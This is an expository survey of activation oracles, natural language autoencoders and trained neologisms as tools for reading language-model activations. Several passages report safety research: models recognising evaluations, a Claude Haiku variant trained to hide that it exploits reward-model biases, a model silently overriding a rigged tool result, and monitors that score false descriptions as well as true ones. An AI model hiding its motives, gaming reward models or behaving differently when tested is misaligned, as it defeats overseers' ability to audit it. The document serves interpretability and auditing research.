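The phrasing of the question can matter as much as the activations. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked a model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model nearly always recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Jo then gave an oracle the activations from 16 of these replies, including the words that stated the recommendation. The oracle identified the recommendation correctly 2 times when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 times when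 asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" But the last question biased the oracle toward "drive", which it answered 19 times out of 23 on unrelated material such as recipes and arithmetic. These are small samples from one model and one question, but they suggest testing each wording on cases with known answers before relying on it.

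Some users now correct for the effect of option order. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results.

A similar bias affects the woman's question. In early tests, oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question, and on one sycophancy test the original oracle got exactly half the cases right. When they instead compared the probabilities the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No", a sycophantic reply ranked above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. If the woman asked such an oracle about a single page of praise, she would probably get a "No" that meant very little. She could learn which replies to distrust by comparing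 the probabilities across many of them.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that can fail to put particular concepts into words even though the activations represent them.

It is also unclear how much these tools help beyond reading the conversation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent had to predict the results of counterfactual experiments on a model. The agent did no better with any of three activation-based tools than with the transcript alone, although similar tools had clearly helped in games with planted secrets. The result held with other agents and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools sometimes revealed useful facts, but misled the agent or missed relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit.

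### Recovering the text first

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether it misread the activation or read it correctly and then reasoned badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps with a method called AVPO. An *inverter* tries to reconstruct a text from the activation at its last token, without seeing any question. A second model, whose weights are frozen, then answers questions using only the inverter's text. A person can check that text against the original.

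Zhao and colleagues first train the inverter to reproduce the source text word for word. This treats every word as equally important, so they follow it with preference training. The inverter writes eight attempts at each text, and each attempt gets a score:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures how well the attempt supports an answer to a question about the gist of the text, and D does the same for a question about a detail. A measures the overlap in names and numbers. Suppose the source contains "Carl", "Reiner" and "2002", and the attempt contains "Carl", "Reiner" and "2003". Two of the three items in each text appear in the other, so A is 2/3. With full marks for gist and half marks for detail, R is 0.35 + 0.175 + 0.2 = 0.725. An attempt that mentions only "an awards ceremony" might get full marks for gist and zero for the rest, so its R would be 0.35. Training then makes the better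 attempt in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Training on the better attempts alone hardly helped.

The table gives results for activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six kinds of text. The inverter in the last two rows is a smaller Qwen model.

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.422 | 0.527 |
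| UAV, the strongest earlier method | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.346 | 0.433 |
| AVPO after preference training | 0.625 | 0.623 |

The gain in gist over UAV is 17.1 percentage points. The largest gain in detail, 9.3 points, came from a version that used the Llama model itself as the inverter. The same language model scored both the training attempts and the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce outputs that model scores highly.

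Zhao and colleagues used a different judge for a test on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, but checked patients' names with a rule. Earlier methods invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases, while AVPO did so in 10%. AVPO mostly left the name out, and gave the right one in only 3% of cases. Preference training also had drawbacks. The share of summaries that got the patient's sex right fell from 96% to 70%, no better than guessing without the activation. In the Qwen version, 37% of the outputs on the main test were at least half repetition.

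The clearer division of labour doesn't solve the problem that Li and colleagues raised. Every part of the score compares the attempt with the source text, so it doesn't reward the inverter for reporting anything else the activation contains. If the woman used AVPO on an activation from just before the chatbot's first compliment, a perfect result would reproduce the chapter and the request for comments that she already has. She still wouldn't know whether the model had detected that the dialogue was wooden.

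## Translating activations into text and back

AVPO scores a description against the source text, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the activation itself. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer that writes the description and a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

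An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few dictionary items at a time, while the code in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a text of fewer than 500 tokens, which a person can read without looking up labels. Training an NLA doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can use activations from any text. The user also doesn't have to know what to ask.

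### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations they will translate. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted where one token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description z. The reconstructor is a shortened copy that ends at the layer h came from. It processes z, and a final learned step turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, R(z). Training scales every activation to length 1 and then tries to reduce the average squared error:

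L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Plain copies of the target model fail at this because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a *warm start*. They cut passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage the verbalizer is imitating Claude's guesses about which features the target model uses. It keeps the style of these summaries, short paragraphs on separate topics, through the rest of its training.

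The next stage trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, because a description consists of whole words and training can't pass small corrections back through it. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation h and gets a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖² for each description z. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), one description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), and another leads it to (0, 1). The rewards are −0.08 and −0.40, with an average of −0.24. Training makes the first description more likely, because its reward is above average, and the second less likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to bring its output for both descriptions closer to h.

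This reward does not require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers' text became garbled while their reconstruction scores rose. Training therefore includes a penalty for choosing words very differently than the verbalizer did after the warm start.

To report how well an NLA reconstructs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

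FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score rises with the logarithm of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

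For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Reading activations also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each one. Describing every token of the woman's 5,000-token chapter would produce about 2.5 million tokens.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completes with a line ending in "rabbit". They recorded the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The verbalizer's description of this activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme.

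To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Suppose the original text reconstructs to (0.6, 0.8) and the edited text to (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the first from the second gives Δ = (0.2, −0.2) and cancels the errors the two reconstructions share. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and α is 0.5, the program moves h a distance of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in the direction of Δ, to about (4.8, 2.2).

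At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in an older model, Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

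A vector built from a text full of the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem by asking Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of one activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit did not tell it to give odd numbers. The original behaviour is fragile, and it did not reappear when they tried the public version of the model.

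In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading of this result. The vector may work like a line added to the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. If so, the experiment shows that the activation affects which number the model chooses, but not that the verbalizer described a belief the model already held.

### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

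Researchers can also use descriptions to find possible explanations, which they can then check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

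This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from faint clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably the most convincing of their case studies, because they confirmed their suspicion without relying on the verbalizer.

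They also examined a case in which Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each dictionary item contributes to an output, supported this account.

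Questioning an Activation Oracle would have been a hard way to find the language problem, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian. The question would also have given the oracle a cue to guess from. Bauer and colleagues expected further training to turn verbalizers into better oracles, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it. The resulting oracles beat ones trained only on questions, but first training a model to predict the tokens before an activation was simpler and often worked about as well.

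### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, described the activation at each one, and had a language model check whether any description referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

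One positive description out of 50 was enough to flag a response, so if one description in a thousand mentioned a test by accident, about 5% of responses would be wrongly flagged. The rate seems similar in the ordinary conversations used for comparison, where the method flagged two of 50 sessions of people using Claude for programming. Both sessions were about designing evaluations.

The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. According to Anthropic, the method flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of responses in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. It flagged under 1% of conversations from ordinary users who had agreed to share their data.

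Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its beliefs. They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the share of flagged responses rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

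These controls make it likely that the method detects something about evaluations, but the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage that mentioned it. Šekrst and Geld add that the controls would give the same results if the activations represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Some of the flagged descriptions fit this explanation, such as one about a question in the style of a known science exam, which a model could recognise without suspecting that it was being tested.

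### An audit for a hidden motive

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They trained it on invented documents about 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. They then taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it puts chocolate into recipes because reward models supposedly like chocolate. An AI agent then audited the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models, not just notice the chocolate.

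Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the model's training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. A typical winner got the model to show one of its odd habits, used the NLA to describe the activations along the reply, and found the habit labelled as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders tended to reveal the subject of a habit, such as chocolate, but not the idea of a reward-model bias.

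Auditors still found the motive only about one time in seven, and NLAs did not help them find significantly more odd habits. Auditors who could search the invented documents did well without an NLA. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described particular biases but never mentioned reward models, so the successful NLAs used a layer just before the midpoint.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned from the invented documents too. Like the decoders that Li and colleagues tested, it may have drawn some of its answer from its own knowledge. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to find the model's hidden motive, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained the motive.

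### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Auditors often have both the original model and the altered one. They can run both on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ(x) = h_altered(x) − h_original(x)

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave activation differences to the verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open models. Since those verbalizers had only been trained to describe whole activations, the team started with arithmetic on single words, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman". If the arithmetic carries over to the descriptions, the result should mention "queen". Over about 30,000 analogies, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the right word when the team used the activations at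 the words themselves. The descriptions almost never contained the subtracted word.

The team then tested Taboo models. They subtracted the original model's activations from each Taboo model's on prompts unrelated to the game, and the descriptions of the differences contained the secret word for most of the models. The best positions were before the user's message, where no prompt could have revealed the word. The words "book" and "song" appeared in descriptions of many of the models, so finding either one is weak evidence that it is the secret word.

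Further training on differences gave a bonus for descriptions that contained the right word. On Qwen models whose secret words were held out of the training, this raised the average share of descriptions containing the right word from 9.2% to 35.8%. On a Gemma model, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The method did worse on models trained to give a particular kind of bad advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, an AI judge gave it an average of 2.67 for identifying what the training had changed, compared with 3.18 for an Activation Oracle and 3.55 for a method that combines several older tools. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The method's descriptions tended to open with labels like "Blog-style article tone" and mention the subject of the bad advice only in passing.

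Verbalizers mostly still worked on lightly altered copies of the model they were built for. On a copy with heavy extra training on computer code, the NLA's reconstructions were so poor that Blasi Núñez and colleagues considered the NLA unusable.

### Themes, details and repeated claims

The rabbit description also contained "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions of ordinary texts into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims that named someone or quoted something. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject.

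Part of the reason must be that a vague claim is easier to get right. "Korean history" fits many more texts than the name of a chronicle does. Repetition is a more useful clue. When the researchers described the last ten tokens of each text, claims that came up at several of them were more likely to be true.

If the woman had such a tool, she should pay more attention to "reluctance to criticise" if it appeared in eight neighbouring descriptions than to a detailed account of the model's motive that appeared in only one. But both rules are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and nobody has shown that they work for claims about what the model is doing.

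### Telling activations apart without describing them

Suppose the verbalizer describes the activation just before the chatbot's first compliment as "feedback on the opening chapter of a novel, and the model wants to please the author". The part about the chapter may be enough for the reconstructor to approximate the activation. The woman cares about the motive, but changing it to "the model admires the prose" might hardly change the reconstruction.

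Šekrst and Geld distinguish an *identifying* clause, which picks out an activation, from a *characterizing* clause, which describes what the activation does. They argue that a characterizing clause affects the reconstruction score only through where its words move the reconstructed vector, so a false clause can score as well as a true one. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough to pick him out and still be wrong about what he did.

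Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), which arrived at the same kind of training independently, shows that a description can identify its activation and still get details of the text wrong. Chalnev described 1,000 activations from a Qwen model and turned each description back into an activation. The closest of the originals was the right one 95.7% of the time. But when the text was about Alice giving away apples, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval score mostly confirms that the round trip works. On each of six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, a probe on the raw activations was more accurate than a language model that read the descriptions. When the text was a multiplication with a two-digit answer, the descriptions never contained the answer, although a probe could identify its first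 digit every time.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether reconstruction can distinguish true descriptions from false ones, using the released NLA for a Qwen model. The test treats the verbalizer's own description as true and scores each candidate by how close its reconstruction comes to the activation. The verbalizer's description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than copies of itself with one claim falsified in only 60.2% of comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is consistent with guessing, which would give 50%.

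In one conversation, the rival description differed by a single word, "copyright" in place of "trademark". The table shows how much, on average, such changes increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation. That angle was already about 22 degrees for the original descriptions.

| Text given to the reconstructor | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| The description of another conversation | 23.86° |
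| A light paraphrase of the true description | 1.78° |
| The true description with one claim falsified | 0.06° |

A true description in different words therefore scored worse than a false one in nearly the same words. Denamganaï's test favoured the NLA because it used the model trained with the verbalizer as the judge and gave that judge the activation, which no human reader would have. However, the test covered only one model and 35 to 40 conversations. It also tested only claims about the conversation, and claims about the model's own processing could do better or worse.

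Changing the warm start is another way to check what the reconstruction score rewards. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner used the warm start to teach the verbalizer to make implausible statements about the text, then trained it as usual. Denamganaï reports that its FVE reached 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's share had been 21% before reinforcement learning, so training for reconstruction reduced it. Some of the plausibility of NLA descriptions evidently comes from the summaries used in the warm start.

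*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* evaluated the released NLAs on maths problems and found that they were similarly weak on details. One test varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar. For all three open models, the average activation over these variants predicted their activations better than the NLA's reconstructions did, so the FVE within the set was below 0. Another language model wrote ten descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of the ten could reconstruct the activation as well as the NLA's description, though a single attempt usually did worse.

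Among the 123 easiest problems, the Gemma model's descriptions clearly pointed to its answer in 42% of the cases where it was right, and in none of the 78 where it was wrong. A verbalizer that inferred the problem from the activation and solved it would produce the same pattern. It is also possible that models of this size do little reasoning before they answer, leaving little for the verbalizer to describe.

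### How far the paraphrase and claim-removal tests answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor communicate through something other than the plain meaning of the text. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï found similar results using rewrites by a model that had not trained with the pair. The median loss from a rewrite was 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, though the loss exceeded 25% for about one rewrite in twenty.

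These results are good evidence that the released NLAs rely mainly on ordinary meanings rather than a secret code. They don't show whether those meanings are true, because a claim like "The model admires the prose" survives translation into French equally well whether or not it is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to answering the objection by deleting individual claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so true claims do help the reconstructor more. The difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

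Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims concerned the input text. They add that, in the same test, deleting a false claim related to the subject lowered the score more than deleting an unrelated false claim. This is what would happen if the score measured closeness, since a measure of truth would treat both claims as equally worthless. False claims should also have become rarer during training if the reward penalised them much, but their rate stayed roughly flat, which surprised Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

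So claim removal shows a weak link between reconstruction and truth for facts about the text, but it doesn't test claims about motives. To test those, Šekrst and Geld propose reusing the method from the couplet. A researcher could change "wants to please the author" to "wants to give an honest opinion" and reconstruct both versions. If the reconstruction doesn't change, its score was never evidence for the claim. If it does, she can steer the model with the difference between them and see whether it praises weak chapters less. Even then, the result would depend on a good measure of unearned praise, and the steering could fail for other reasons, as it did about half the time with "mouse".

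### Private codes and training the model itself

Paraphrasing the released NLAs' explanations revealed little sign of private codes, but similar training can produce them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) built small models that read stories and marketplace scenes made from fixed templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording from the verbalizer, as in the example of the swapped colour words. Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. Dependence on the coded wording fell sharply, while dependence on true claims remained.

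Dingeto also audited a released NLA for a Qwen model by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The cause seems to differ from the one in the small models. Specific facts were much harder to read from the activations than the gist, even with a probe, so the verbalizer may have been filling in details that the activations did not contain.

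If so, a better verbalizer would not help. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstructor depends on raised the training score, but Dingeto's separate audit found no improvement. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During training, it adds simple linear predictors that must read chosen content from the model's activations, so the training minimises

language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss for the chosen content

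where w sets how much the chosen content matters. In the small models, newly trained verbalizers then described this content correctly almost every time and developed no codes. The cost was tiny, an increase of 0.001 in the language-modelling loss.

Results on Pythia-160M, a real language model, were more mixed. A new probe trained on its activations ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that edited descriptions to lie while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lying, but the probe still ranked truth above lies 95% of the time. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance. The verbalizer itself stated the chosen content correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, so a user would do better to rely on the probe than on the verbalizer's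 text. Someone also has to choose the content before training and label it correctly. For flattery, that would mean judging whether the praise in a great many replies was earned.

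## Teaching a model new words for concepts

Verbalizers and oracles answer in ordinary English. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that English is part of the reason AI is hard to understand, because its words don't fit the concepts machines learn or some of the precise things people want from machines. They propose *neologisms*, new words that both people and the model can use.

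The case for teaching models new words rests on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that look shared would probably differ on close inspection. In 2017, OpenAI found a single number in a network that tracked whether a review was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Because the name is familiar, researchers may assume that the neuron also behaves like human sentiment in other ways. A new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind them to check.

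Hewitt and colleagues say a successful word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around someone's table would be too specific to reuse, while "thing" is too general to be informative. "Doomscroll" and "vibe" fall between these extremes. By this standard, a complete record of a network's calculations is too specific, and a benchmark score tends to be too general. "Praise the chapter hasn't earned" seems about right, since it applies to many replies and excludes many others.

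### Would existing words do?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, since they can do things that people don't know how to do. They are replying to the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. The evidence on convergence is compatible with their view, because new words would mostly be needed for fine distinctions, where models agree least.

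A harder objection to answer is that English already has enough words, because people can always describe a new concept with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions get in the way, as they would if people had to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and that short words combine easily, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it doesn't show that we need them to understand AI.

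Other critics want an exact account of how a network works, without abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped a roundworm's entire nervous system and still don't understand the animal. They also acknowledge that naming a machine's concept is not the same as understanding it.

### Training one embedding

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. To teach it a word for flattering answers, they added the token "~flattery" to its vocabulary and gave the token an embedding copied from an unrelated word, "single". They froze everything else in the model.

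They then added "Give me a ~flattery answer." to 700 varied questions. A stronger model, told to flatter the user as much as possible, wrote the preferred answers. The rejected answers showed Gemma's default behaviour. Three samples per question gave 2,100 training instances per concept.

Training adjusts only the new embedding. Let g₁ be how much the log probability of the preferred answer has risen above its value in the original model, and g₂ the same for the rejected answer. The loss is

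−log σ(β(g₁ − g₂)) − log σ(βg₁)

where β is a constant. At the start both gains are zero, so the loss is about 1.39. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log probability from −50 to −30 and lowers the rejected answer's from −20 to −25. Then g₁ is 20 and g₂ is −5, and with β at 0.2 the loss falls to about 0.02. The first term rewards preferring one answer to the other. The second rewards making the preferred answer more likely in absolute terms, so training can't succeed just by making the default answer unlikely. Training with only the preferred answers worked less well, closing 70% of the behavioural gap on average instead of 92%.

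The gap is the difference between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers:

gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

An AI judge rated Gemma's ordinary answers 1.6 out of 10 for flattery on average, and the training answers 8.5. Using the new word closed 103% of the gap, so Gemma's answers were slightly more flattering than the training answers. The other columns of the table show how well the model's own definitions worked in place of the words.

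| Concept | New word | Long definition | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

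Unlike fine-tuning, teaching a model a new word leaves its behaviour unchanged when the user leaves the word out. Using a steering vector requires access to the model's activations even after training, but here the user just types the word.

### Compared with a plain instruction

Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five concepts, such as references to islands and forms of the word "write", from AxBench, the benchmark on which steering vectors had scored far below prompts. The new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 out of 2, and prompts that described the concepts in English scored between 1.72 and 1.92. The scores were nearly tied for every concept except references to payments, where the prompt did better. This is a good result for a method that changes one embedding, although the new words did no better than the descriptions used to generate their training data.

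Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, got similar results with a different model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, against 94.8% for the written instruction. Their word for answers suited to young children closed 69.2%, against 85.7% for the instruction. Both words beat a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for each word. But some of the fine-tuned model's answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and Park and colleagues did not search for the best fine-tuning settings.

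So for concepts that English can already name, a new word seems to offer little that an instruction doesn't. The case for neologisms depends on concepts that are hard to ask for in English. The 2025 position paper gives the example of a Gemma model that nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number, a chance that random guessing would exceed in two tries. A word trained on varied answers to other questions made its guesses much more diverse.

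In the same paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried to capture a machine's concept. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among its lowest-scored answers, so the word captured some of its standards. The effect on the scores was modest, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4 out of 5. "Extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 and "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2.

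### Putting several words in one request

A real word should combine with others, as "house" and "boat" do in "houseboat". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained three words together, for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. English has no ordinary word for the last. They compared the trained words with a prompt containing five examples of the wanted combination.

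The examples worked better for short answers alone, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the new word. For probable answers, the new word succeeded 67% of the time and the examples 28%. When a request combined all three concepts, the harmonic mean of the success rates was 0.48 for the new words and 0.39 for the examples. Neither method is reliable for combined requests, but the new words helped most with the concept that is hardest to describe.

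Words trained separately combine less well. In another test by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, requests with two such words closed 52% of the gap on average. Training each word in a range of sentences, instead of always in "Give me a … answer", raised this to 76%. Park and colleagues saw a steeper drop when they asked for an answer that was both short and suited to children. The share of the gap closed on child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%, while the answers stayed fairly short.

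Researchers have since tried to train tokens to work in combination. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. They trained each token to make the model produce the same probabilities as it did with the written instruction. They then froze these tokens and trained one more, meaning "and", on pairs of behaviours. The "and" token also worked with behaviours it had not been trained with, and with three behaviours at once. The model followed combined instructions more accurately with the tokens than with written instructions, and most accurately with both. The researchers chose behaviours that a program can check, so the results don't show whether a token for sycophancy would combine as well.

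In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) used new words to teach a model skills. They first noticed that some existing words already work this way. Adding "XOR", the name of a logical operation, to a few examples helped models carry out the operation more than a written description did. "XNOR", which is about 15 times rarer in print, didn't help.

They then trained a small model on simple operations on digits and taught it two more, each with its own word of 20 tokens. One shifts the digits to the right, turning 472 into 247, and the other turns odd digits into 0 and even ones into 1. Although the model had never seen the two words together, it could apply both operations to the same number, turning 472 into 110. It did this much more accurately than a model given up to 100 examples of each operation.

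Words of five tokens were enough for near-perfect accuracy on combinations like those in training. On combinations with an operation left out of training, accuracy rose with word length up to about 20 tokens and then fell. Berthon and colleagues suggest that a word with too much capacity encodes the training examples instead of the skill. This resembles the rule about abstraction, since a word that stores too much detail is hard to reuse.

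Berthon and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary language, using two forms of argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. They trained a word for each on 300 examples, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could then write short texts that contained both forms. The prompts also included an English definition and an example of each argument, but these alone had not been enough before training.

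### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues were surprised to find that Gemma could describe its new words, even though its training included no definitions. They call this *self-verbalization*. When they asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers had to write the opening of each reply, such as "Ok, ~wrong responses are characterized by". Without such an opening, a model often treats the new word as a typo, according to *We're talking past our models*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

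A model can also make up a definition, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues check each one with *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word with the model's definition and measure how much of the same behaviour it produces. When Gemma offered "unrivaled" as a synonym for "~flattery", they asked it questions followed by "Give me an unrivaled answer." Adding this instruction closed 25% of the gap.

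The longer definitions came from asking Gemma 12 questions about the word and having a Gemini model turn the answers into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, while Gemma's first synonym closed 25%. The 25% average falls to 15% without one case, the synonym "statement" for single-sentence answers.

Some of the synonyms seem to come from the starting embedding instead of the training. The word for answers that overuse "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

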